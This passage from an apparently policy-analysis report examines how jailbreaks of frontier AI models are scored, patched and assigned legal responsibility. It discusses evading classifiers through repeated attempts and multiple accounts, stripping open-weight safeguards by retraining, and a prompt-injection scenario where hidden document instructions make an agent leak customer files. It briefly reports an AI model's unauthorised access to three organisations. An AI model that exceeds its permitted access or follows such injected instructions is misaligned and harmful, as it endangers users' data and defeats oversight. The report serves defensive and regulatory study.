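Moussouris's claim that nobody can meaningfully fix the behaviour is hard to fit into this scheme. Under the draft, the lack of a near-term remedy is a reason to raise the level, but it is unclear whether assessors may still raise it after a zero for capability gain has stopped the scoring.

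### Who does the scoring, and against what baseline

A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models has a reason to score them low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that AI companies like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testers, so admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. The rule against lowering a calculated level helps only a little, because the developer can still choose a low estimate of capability gain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers be able to appeal to an independent expert, and that developers publish how often they overrule the expert. Eventually, they want an outside body to do the scoring.

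Resilient Cyber proposes moving the work to an organisation such as OWASP instead, whose AI Vulnerability Scoring System had reached version 0.8. Both proposals come from interested parties. Gleave runs a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of the OWASP project. Their objection is still sound, and sharing the test prompts and comparison results with qualified outsiders would address much of it.

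CNAS wants government agencies to judge the severity of jailbreaks on a scale that CNAS proposes. Three of its axes, universality, unlocks and diffusion, resemble Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also over a long autonomous task. Anthropic's scale doesn't measure depth separately, although Anthropic's classifiers concentrate on long tasks.

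The moving baseline is harder to fix. For the kinds of attack on which Kimi K3.1 Pro has caught up with Mythos 5, a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 that would have been critical in June might now add little to what an attacker can do, even if Anthropic had done nothing about it. That assessment is sensible for an official deciding whether to act urgently, since an attacker could download Kimi instead, but it is a poor guide for a customer who wants to know which company protects its models best.

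Developers could also use the baseline to excuse their own jailbreaks by pointing to each other's. If one prompt gets the same attack out of five companies' models, each company might cite the other four as evidence that its own jailbreak adds nothing. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a programme that collects jailbreak reports, treats such a prompt as more severe. Four of the ten points in its score depend on how many vendors and models the technique affects. A prompt that works on all five vendors and 31 models it counts gets all four points, while one that works on a single model gets about half a point.

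A jailbreak scale could keep the capability gain measured on the day of discovery and publish a second, dated figure for the current gain. CVSS makes a similar separation. Log4Shell received a base score of 10.0, the maximum, according to CloudSEK's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* (2026), and that score did not fall when scanners became able to detect the flaw. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification from the body that maintains CVSS, puts facts that change over time, such as whether exploit code is public, in a separate group of threat metrics.

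Neither figure would reflect where a model is used. Resilient Cyber compares a jailbroken customer-service chatbot with a jailbroken agent that can change a company's live systems. The technique might be identical, but the agent could do far more damage. The model's developer often doesn't know what the agent can reach, though the company that deploys it does.

Anthropic called its July scale an early draft, and the main development since then came from the Frontier Model Forum. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10 that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gain, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These criteria are close to Anthropic's. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so its rating has a better chance of becoming a common standard, but the companies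 behind it still make the models it would grade.

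## What counts as a patch for an AI model

A severity rating helps a developer decide how quickly to act on a jailbreak, but the developer also needs to know when the jailbreak is fixed. David Sacks said the administration wanted to lift its restriction once Anthropic had patched the Fable 5 jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Software engineers can usually check whether a patch has worked, but fixes for a model are harder to check, and most leave the underlying ability in place.

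### Software patches and model remedies

A good software patch has five properties. Engineers have located the cause of the flaw, the change is local, a test shows the flaw is gone, users can install the new version, and the program's other functions still work. The OpenBSD flaw came from a missing check on the start of a reported data range. A programmer can add the check in a few lines, send the forged report again to confirm the machine no longer crashes, and run the usual tests to make sure ordinary connections keep working.

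Software patches often fail to fix a vulnerability completely. The maintainers of log4j released a fix for Log4Shell in December 2021, learned that it was incomplete in some configurations, and had to publish further versions within weeks. But they could work out why the first fix was incomplete, because people can read the code and follow what it does.

The table compares six remedies for a jailbreak of a hosted model with this ideal.

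| Remedy | Cause located? | Local change? | Test shows the flaw gone? | Reaches users? | Other functions survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | No | The weights stay the same, but the classifier may block unrelated requests | Only for the prompts tested | At once | Mostly, with more false alarms |
| More safety training | Rarely | No, it changes weights that the model uses for everything | Only for the prompts tested | When the provider switches to the new weights | Usually, but testers have to check again |
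| Altered instructions | No | The text is short, but its effects may spread | Only for the prompts tested | At once | Usually |
| Closer monitoring | No | Yes | No, the model still answers | At once | Yes, with less privacy |
| Narrower access | No | Yes | No, the jailbreak still works for anyone with access | At once | Only for those who keep access |
| Withdrawal | No | No | Yes, on the provider's servers | At once | No |

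Nobody can locate the cause of a jailbreak the way a programmer locates a missing check, because the model learned only roughly which requests to refuse. Probes can detect patterns in a model's internal computations that tend to accompany harmful requests, which helps to recognise such requests but doesn't explain why the model would answer them.

More safety training comes closest to changing the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that some earlier models needed extra cautionary instructions to keep them from overwriting users' files, and that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without them. The largest version, Sol, scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and equalled it on a measure that also required the model to finish the task. OpenAI had to measure task completion too, because training a model to be careful can also make it less useful.

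Instructions are quicker to change. OpenAI uses the model's instructions to set out when an agent must ask the user before taking a risky action, partly so that it can update these rules quickly if a problem appears. This is a sensible way to correct unintentional mistakes, but it is weaker against jailbreaks, many of which work by getting a model to ignore its instructions.

Access rules reduce the number of people who can use the jailbreak, and monitoring reduces the time they have before the provider notices, but the jailbreak still works. Withdrawal is the only remedy in the table that certainly ends misuse of a hosted model, but it also ends all legitimate use.

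Providers can deliver most of these remedies far faster than software makers can, since customers don't have to install anything, but customers may not know that anything has changed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Fable 5 at first silently gave worse answers to people who wanted help with training frontier models. After a backlash, Anthropic quickly changed this so that Opus 4.8 would answer such requests and users would know about the switch. A company that has tested its own product with a hosted model needs to know about such changes, because a new safeguard can break the product overnight.

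### The repair of Fable 5

After the Amazon finding, Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to recognise and block the reported behaviour. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction, the model may still provide some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

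The repair causes harmless requests to be flagged more often during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic promised to refine the classifier. Fable 5's filters were already strict at launch. Understanding AI judged them almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, and gave the model's handling of the question "What is protein?" as an example.

All of these results are Anthropic's own. In its post, the company doesn't say how much false alarms increased, how many times it tried the technique, or how much it varied the wording. Without these details, readers can't weigh the benefit of the repair against the added false alarms.

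CAISI's outside testing can't show that the repair made a difference, because the testers also thought highly of the version that let the technique through. Their favourable verdict is reassuring about the system as a whole, but it is known only through Anthropic, on which Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also relies.

Opus 4.8, which answers the blocked requests, was one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5 when Anthropic repeated Amazon's examples. A user who asks Fable 5 to fix insecure code may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards prevent it. The repair did not make the easy flaws in Amazon's report much harder to find. It is useful in harder cases, where Fable 5 could find something that Opus 4.8 could not.

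Measured against the five properties of a software patch, the new classifier does well on delivery and reasonably well on testing, but it left the cause alone and somewhat impaired other functions. The impairment wasn't permanent. Fable 5.2 later blocked far fewer cyber requests than its predecessor, so repairing a classifier can mean loosening it as well as tightening it. Anthropic has made a similar correction in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company wants to widen researchers' access through better classifiers and trusted-access programmes, even though beneficial biology is often difficult to distinguish from harmful biology.

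### What a 99% block rate means

A 99% block rate sounds close to complete protection, but an attacker can try more than once. Suppose that each attempt fails 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Anthropic's figure is "over 99%", so the actual rate could be well above that. At 99.9%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls to about 10%.

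Real attempts are not independent. A classifier that blocks a request will usually block the same request again, so repeating it achieves less than the formula suggests. In an extreme case, a classifier might miss every request about one software project in a hundred and catch all the rest. If attackers chose projects at random, it would block 99% of requests. But an attacker asking about the missed project would succeed on the first try, while an attacker asking about any other project would never succeed. Skilled attackers can also do better than the formula suggests, because they learn from each refusal and change their approach.

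Monitoring limits the number of attempts. If Anthropic banned an account after ten blocked requests, the chance of success before the ban would be 1 − 0.99^10, or just under 10%. But an attacker who could open ten accounts would have 100 attempts again, and a 63% chance of success. How well monitoring protects a model therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to open another account and whether the provider can tell that the same person is behind all ten.

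An attacker may need more than one success. OpenAI assumes that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, and designs its safeguards to put a barrier at each one. If an attack needed five blocked answers, and each attempt had a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 independent attempts at each answer would have a 63% chance of getting any given one, but only about a 10% chance (0.63^5) of getting all five. A universal jailbreak unlocks every step at once, which is a good reason to worry much more about it than about a narrow jailbreak with the same success rate.

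Classifiers also flag harmless requests by mistake, and when attackers are rare, these false alarms can far outnumber the attacks caught. Suppose that 100 of 10 million requests are malicious. A classifier that catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the harmless requests will raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct.

On these figures, a provider that banned users after a single flag would ban about a thousand innocent customers for each attacker, if every flag came from a different user. Having people read the flagged conversations instead, at five minutes each, would take about 8,300 hours. Fable 5's two-stage design reduces this burden. If the second classifier dismissed 99% of the first one's false alarms and kept all the real attacks, 1,000 false alarms would remain, and about one in eleven of the remaining flags would be a real attack.

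Repeated flags are better evidence of misuse than a single flag, but flags on legitimate work also tend to come from the same customers. Someone who writes security software may trigger the classifier all day, and the provider then needs to know who the customer is.

### What defence research has achieved

Classifiers have improved considerably. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifier system reduced the share of successful jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic trained the system on artificial examples that it generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The system added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points.

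The next version examines each answer together with the request that produced it, because an answer can look innocent alone but harmful in context. This change more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks in human testing but increased computing costs by half. Anthropic then reduced those costs by putting a cheap probe in front of the larger classifier, an arrangement it later used for Fable 5. The whole system adds about 1% to computing costs. In a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. At that rate, the 10 million requests in the earlier example would produce about 5,000 false alarms, and about one flag in 50 would be correct.

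Those results come from a system aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A cyber classifier is likely to raise more false alarms for the same level of protection, because programmers constantly ask for help with insecure code, while most people never ask how to make a nerve agent.

In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the new system. No one had found a universal jailbreak when Anthropic published the results. But the average attempt took about half a minute, so the large number of attempts is weak evidence of how well the system would resist a specialist who spends a week developing one idea. Anthropic describes two broad kinds of weakness that remained in the earlier classifiers and expects attackers to develop new strategies.

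A successful jailbreak can also make the model less capable. In Anthropic's tests, some attacks reduced a model's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to as little as 32%. Someone who gets past the classifier with such an attack has a much weaker assistant than a legitimate customer. But the effect varied between attacks, and Anthropic worries that future ones will preserve more of the model's ability.

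Other researchers have concentrated on fixing jailbreaks quickly, since some will always get through. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues took a single example of each new jailbreak technique, had a language model generate many variations on it, and used those to retrain a classifier. The classifier then blocked nearly all close variants and most of the more distant ones. This is evidence against what Barton-Cooper and Gleave report as Google's view, that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term efforts across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

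A developer can also change the design that allowed a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak that government testers developed against an earlier set of classifiers. Anthropic decided to restructure the safeguards to address the whole class of jailbreaks instead of blocking only that technique. For several other findings, it patched the particular weakness. Similarly, a programmer can correct a single unsafe calculation or move the program to a language that prevents that kind of mistake. Redesign is more reliable in software, because a language can rule out a kind of mistake everywhere, while a redesigned classifier can still misclassify a request.

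### How long safeguards hold

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the longest official record of attempts to break these defences. By late 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, though the effort required had risen sharply. Its experts broke one leading system's biological safeguards in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. For another leading system, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

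The two systems are not enough to establish a steady trend. In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, slightly less than the seven hours it needed for the earlier biological safeguards. The difficulty depends partly on the subject, and AISI has usually found safeguards outside biology much easier to break. It also depends on how much effort the company puts into its defences, and AISI found that some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks.

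Making a model more capable does not necessarily make it safer. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, differences in general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the system that monitors it is weaker and can't interpret a conversation that the model can. Developers therefore have to improve the safeguards with each new model.

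Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also make Anthropic's finding about weakened models less reassuring. AISI reports that its universal jailbreaks extracted answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The best attacks apparently don't reduce capability much, even if many cruder ones do.

Official testers have had more trouble checking whether a repair works. After AISI reported the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. An independent retest is useful only if testers get the same configuration as the public, including the filters, instructions and account rules.

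OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It also made the Sol model's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and gave users an easy way to retry a blocked request on a weaker model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave nevertheless wrote in August that a universal jailbreak had made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's approach to jailbreaks is closer to continuous maintenance than to a single repair. Its policy is to reproduce each reported jailbreak, mitigate it and test again, and it keeps its automated search running after release.

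Safeguards can still be useful despite these results. AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable models can delay misuse and create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a capability before attackers can easily use it. Fable 5's safeguards would have served much of their purpose if they had held for the roughly five months before Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in some of AISI's tests.

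### What no filter can do

Experiments can't rule out a better filter, but several mathematical results suggest that no filter will ever be complete. Most recently, Vassilev proved that no finite set of guardrails withstands every hostile prompt. Glukhov and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *LLM Censorship* (2023), using a classic result in computer science. No procedure can determine what every possible program will do, so no filter can correctly judge every program a model might write. They also point out that a user can assemble something forbidden from individually permissible answers, which a filter that looks at one answer at a time cannot prevent.

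Providers want a filter to use much less computing power than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones, because the filter lacks the computing power to understand requests that the model can understand. Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter outside the model cannot guarantee safety.

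Anthropic's probes avoid part of this problem because they use the model's internal computations, which may contain some trace of a request's meaning if the model has interpreted it correctly. But the theorem that external filters can fail doesn't establish that internal ones will succeed, and Anthropic's evidence for its probes comes from experiments.

These theorems prove that a way through the safeguards exists, but they give little indication of how long an attacker would need to find it. For similar mathematical reasons, no antivirus program can recognise every possible virus, yet antivirus programs stop a great many attacks. Although the theorems rule out a promise that nobody will ever jailbreak Fable 5, they still allow for Anthropic's aim, which was to build safeguards that most criminals would find too expensive to break.

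### Why released weights cannot be patched

Every remedy so far depends on the provider running the model. Once a developer has published the weights, it can release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch to it.

Many people never install software patches, even though the owner of a vulnerable computer is usually the person the flaw endangers and so has a reason to install them. A criminal with a jailbroken model, however, benefits from the flaw and will keep the old version. Automatic updates and public warnings, which help with software, have no effect on someone who wants the model to stay unsafe.

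Prompt injection differs from misuse because the user is the victim. If Moonshot published a version of Kimi that resisted hidden instructions better, a bank that ran the model would have good reason to install it. Developers of open-weight models can therefore still help honest users protect themselves, even though they can't patch the models against misuse by their own users.

Some researchers are trying to build safeguards into a model's weights that are hard to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues repeatedly simulated an attacker retraining the model and adjusted the weights so that the safeguards would survive. They reported that the safeguards withstood thousands of steps of retraining. Qi and colleagues later tested this defence and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and found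 that small changes to the attack, sometimes only a different random starting point, could defeat them. The first result therefore held against a narrower range of attackers than it had seemed to.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising. A model that never learned something has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to unlock. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such material, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. However, they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

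That is a large improvement on earlier defences, but the attack was still small. As a rule of thumb, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about a day on one data-centre chip, and a state or a well-funded gang could afford much more training. AISI considers the evidence for data filtering early and thinks it is unclear how targeted and effective the technique can be in practice.

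Filtering training data is also likely to work less well for hacking than for biology. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant. Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from coding, reasoning and autonomy, so removing texts about exploits might slow a model down, but it could still work out the attacks itself. Removing enough programming material to prevent this would leave the developer without a good programming model. For now, a developer's last reliable chance to limit misuse of a model's cyber capability is when it decides whether to publish the weights.

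### Four standards for "fixed"

No remedy removes every jailbreak, so an instruction to fix a hosted model has to specify how complete the fix must be. There are at least four possible standards.

| Standard | How to test it | What a pass would establish | Fable 5 after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| This technique is blocked | Repeat the reported technique many times | A block rate for that technique | Met, by Anthropic's figures |
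| This class is blocked | Try many techniques that exploit the same weakness | A block rate for the variants tried | Not publicly shown |
| An attack costs more than a set amount | Give expert attackers a fixed budget of time and money | That these attackers needed more | Nobody has published a required amount |
| No jailbreak is possible | No test can confirm it | Nothing, since the next attempt might succeed | Not met, and probably unattainable |

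Blocking one technique is the easiest standard to verify. If a tester makes 300 independent attempts and the safeguards stop all of them, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. The tester needs to vary the wording of the attempts and the code they involve, because near-identical attempts are not independent. But an attacker can switch to a slightly different technique the next day.

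A class-wide standard deals with this if someone can define the class. Defining it is relatively easy when a jailbreak depends on an unusual way of disguising a request, because ordinary users rarely need it. It is much harder for the Amazon finding, where the natural class is every request to repair insecure code. Blocking all of those requests would remove the function that Moussouris wants to protect.

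The standard could instead be how much work a jailbreak takes. Safe manufacturers already use this kind of standard. In the United States, a TL-30 rating means that testers with common tools failed to get into the safe within 30 minutes of working time. A similar rating for Fable 5 might require that a team of experts fail to find a universal cyber jailbreak in 200 hours of work.

AISI's measurements show that testers can make such comparisons, since 10 minutes and seven hours clearly differ. But the rating would depend on the testers' skill and on what the developer gives them. In the 2025 collaboration, Anthropic let government testers see classifier scores, internal documents and versions of the model without safeguards. Outsiders lack this help, so a system that government experts break in a day might take a criminal much longer. The effort needed drops almost to zero once someone posts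 a working jailbreak online, and better automated attackers will reduce it more gradually, so a rating would need a date and regular retests.

No test can confirm that a patch has made a jailbreak impossible, although one successful attempt shows that it hasn't. The theorems on filtering suggest that a useful model can't be made impossible to jailbreak. A provider could meet that standard only by withdrawing the model or making it refuse nearly everything.

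The cost standard is the best of the four for deciding whether a company may keep a model on the market, because it measures how much the safeguards hinder attackers. Blocking the technique is a reasonable minimum response to an individual report. A regulator could require both, and set a higher minimum cost for universal jailbreaks than for narrow ones. It could also limit false alarms so that developers don't pass by blocking ordinary work.

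Sacks's demand does not fit clearly into any of these. He asked Anthropic to fix "the jail-break", in the singular, and Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the issue so that Fable could return to general release as soon as possible. This most naturally means that Anthropic had to block the technique Amazon had found, which its new classifier appears to do.

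But Tom's Hardware also reports that Sacks described the jailbreak as a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. If officials were worried about that separation, blocking one technique would not have satisfied them for long, and they should have asked for evidence about the whole class of jailbreaks or about how difficult an attack would be. Anthropic's first statement addressed the strictest interpretation, that any narrow jailbreak justifies a recall. The company was right that nobody could meet that standard and keep a model on sale.

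Timing made the demand harder to meet even on the narrow reading. Anthropic took about two weeks to train, test and agree on the new classifier, but the order came within days of Amazon's discovery. On June 12 the company could probably have widened Fable 5's safety margin or blocked code repair altogether as a temporary measure, though either would have made the model much less useful to programmers. Apart from those measures, only withdrawal was certain to work that day. Software makers commonly get weeks or months to prepare a patch, and use a temporary workaround if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, which nobody has shown was happening here.

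To get the controls lifted, Anthropic committed to "proactively detect and address security risks", in DW's words. This is a continuing duty, which suits a product that will never be free of jailbreaks. Anthropic has said it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It hasn't set a public deadline for less severe ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers decide these timelines alone, and they want an independent body to publish how long each company takes to fix a jailbreak. Without such figures, or an agreed block rate or attack cost, both officials and Anthropic would struggle to show whether the company had addressed a risk quickly enough.

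## How responsibility divides between developer and deployer

Anthropic could repair Fable 5's safeguards in about two weeks because it ran the whole system. Responsibility is harder to assign when one company trains the model, another connects it to a customer database, and an outsider writes the attack. Responsibility also covers three obligations. A duty to fix means repairing a flaw or limiting its effects. A duty to warn means telling the people who could be harmed or who could protect themselves. Liability means paying for harm that has already happened.

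In ordinary software, these obligations often fall on different organisations. In March 2017 the Apache Software Foundation published a patch for a flaw in Struts, free software for building websites, and warned its users. The credit agency Equifax left one of its sites unpatched, and attackers took personal data on about 147 million people. Because a patch was available, the blame fell on Equifax, which agreed in 2019 to pay up to $700 million. This division doesn't carry over to hosted models, because their customers usually have no patch to install.

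### Principles for assigning responsibility

The obvious candidate to patch a model's vulnerabilities is whoever can change the model, which for a hosted model is the developer. But a deployer can often prevent harm without changing the model, for example by cutting off an agent's access to a payment system.

Responsibility could also depend on who knew about the flaw. Amazon knew about the Fable 5 bypass before Anthropic did but could not retrain the classifier, so knowledge supports a duty to warn better than a duty to fix. Knowledge alone is also a poor basis for liability, because a company that never tested its models would know about fewer flaws and so be liable for fewer. Courts usually avoid this problem by asking what a company should have known.

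Many lawyers and economists would look for the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, an idea associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. American courts have a related test for negligence, from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is careless if it skips a precaution for which

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss. For AI models *P* is mostly guesswork, since nobody has good figures for how often a jailbreak leads to an attack.

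Finally, whoever profits from a model could pay for the harm it does. That seems fair, but several companies profit from Fable 5, including Amazon, which sells access to it and owns part of Anthropic. The principle also exempts a developer that gives its weights away, even if the release does more damage than any paid product.

### A jailbreak of a hosted model

Suppose a criminal jailbreaks Fable 5 and uses it to break into a hospital's network. Most of the principles favor holding Anthropic responsible, because only Anthropic can change the safeguards, it sees jailbreak attempts from all its customers, and it earns money from the model.

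A deployer matters more if it stands between the developer and the user. For example, a start-up might offer a free coding assistant built on Fable 5 without asking visitors for identification. All their requests would reach Anthropic through the start-up's account. Anthropic could see a suspicious request but might not know who sent it, and closing the account would cut off every honest visitor. The start-up would be better placed to check identities, limit retries and ban individual users.

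Nobody can warn the hospital in advance, because nobody knows it is the target. Warnings are useful to other developers, whose models may have the same weakness, and to deployers that can restrict their own products. A public warning that described the technique before a fix was ready would mostly help attackers.

Some harm remains even if the developer and deployer both behave well. The attack may happen before anyone reports the jailbreak, or while the developer is still training a classifier in response. The criminal is liable, but the police may never find them. The hospital, or the patients it can no longer treat, will then bear the loss unless the law shifts it to someone else.

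### An agent hijacked by prompt injection

Suppose an insurance company builds an agent on a hosted model to process claims and connects it to a mailbox, the customer database and outgoing email. A claimant submits a document with hidden instructions to send other customers' files to an outside address, and the agent follows them.

According to the programmer Simon Willison, the danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The insurer created this combination and can break it by removing any one of the three. It could also have an employee approve each email to a new address. The model's developer doesn't know what the insurer has connected to the model, but it can train the model to ignore hidden instructions, which helps every customer. The maker of the connecting software is at fault if its own approval step can be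 bypassed, as in the Amazon Strands flaw.

The cheapest precaution depends on what others do, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the insurer faces a 2% chance each year of a hijacking that costs $5 million, an expected loss of $100,000 a year. An approval step costs $20,000 a year and prevents 90% of that loss, so the insurer should adopt it. The developer has 1,000 such customers and could halve everyone's remaining risk by spending another $10 million a year on training.

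If no customer has an approval step, the training costs $10 million and prevents $50 million in losses. If every customer has one, only $10 million of expected loss remains, and the training prevents just $5 million of it. On these figures, the developer should pay for the training once more than about one customer in nine neglects the approval step. A developer that sells to thousands of small firms should expect at least that much neglect, so it can't rely on its instructions alone. The insurer's approval step is worthwhile with or without the training.

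The developer should also tell customers how often hidden instructions succeed in its tests, because an insurer can hardly choose sensible controls without that number. The insurer has to warn the people whose data it lost. In the EU, data-protection law already gives it 72 hours to notify the regulator of such a breach. These duties don't resolve cases where a hidden instruction is so plausible that the employee approves it, or where a small firm never understood the danger.

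### An open-weight model with its safeguards removed

In the hardest case, someone downloads an open-weight model, retrains it so it no longer refuses anything, and posts the new version online. A criminal then uses that version against the same hospital.

The developer can't repair a stripped copy of its model. A website hosting the copy can delete it, and a cloud company can close the account of a customer who runs it, but neither can remove a copy from a criminal's own machine. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines mistakes by distributors as well as by developers and governments. Including distributors is sensible because they may be the last organisations able to slow the spread of a stripped model.

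A developer gives up control of a model when it publishes the weights, so any serious duty has to apply to the decision to publish. The developer can expect someone to remove the safeguards, so a careful one would first remove them itself, test what the model can do without them, and use the results to decide whether to publish. If it publishes anyway, it can still warn defenders about the abilities it found.

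Almost everything else is not covered. The person who removed the model's safeguards may be anonymous, the developer may be in a country where the hospital cannot realistically sue, and the criminal may be in a third country. Protection then depends on the hospital and the people who maintain its software.

### The law in December 2026

No law assigns all these duties. The main ones apply to different companies and took effect, or will take effect, at different times.

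| Law | Who has the duty | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Reduce risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Since August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Fix vulnerabilities and report those under attack | Reporting from September 11, 2026; most other duties from December 11, 2027 |
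| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | Compensate people harmed by defective products | Products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | Publish safety information and report critical incidents | Since January 1, 2026 |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Most businesses | Avoid unfair or deceptive practices | In force for decades |

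Article 55 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a duty to fix the model itself. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them against hostile users, assess and mitigate those risks, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which gives more detail. Under the code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, safeguards should be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks and retraining, given how the developer releases the model. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the developer must take appropriate measures, which may include restricting or recalling the model.

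The code is more specific about reporting incidents than about fixing vulnerabilities. After learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, a developer has five days to report it to the EU's AI Office, or two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. A developer that never learns of its model's role in the hospital attack has nothing to report. The code sets no deadline for fixing a jailbreak that has harmed nobody, but it does put some pressure on the developer to fix it, because the developer generally can't delay its independent evaluators from publishing a finding by more than 30 business days.

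The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the office can demand documents and access to models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on July 27, left these powers intact but postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the changes affect both companies that develop AI systems and those that use them. EU officials can therefore enforce the duties of frontier developers now, but many duties of deployers have not yet taken effect.

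*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report, says the requests concern OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act applies. One difficulty may be that a law built around products on the European market is hard to apply to an accident in a developer's own tests.

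When another company builds a model into its product, the developer keeps the duties for the model and the deployer takes on those for the finished system, according to PPC Land. A company that alters a model becomes responsible for the altered version only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, as a rule of thumb, an alteration meets this threshold when it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

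That rule of thumb works badly when someone strips a model's safeguards. If a model took 10^25 operations to train, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24. Someone who removed its refusals with 10^20 operations would be about 33,000 times below the threshold, despite greatly increasing the risk. The AI Office could still rely on the broader test of a significant change in systemic risk. The original developer has duties too, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk. But under the code, its duty to protect the weights from theft ends once it publishes them, since anyone can then download them.

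The Cyber Resilience Act's rules on vulnerabilities are much like standard software engineering practice. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72. From December 2027, it must also fix vulnerabilities without delay throughout a support period, normally at least five years. If the flaw is in someone else's component, the manufacturer must tell whoever maintains it. These rules suit a coding tool that runs on a user's computer. The Act mostly doesn't cover a hosted model offered purely as a service, though a model that a product needs in order to work may count as part of that product.

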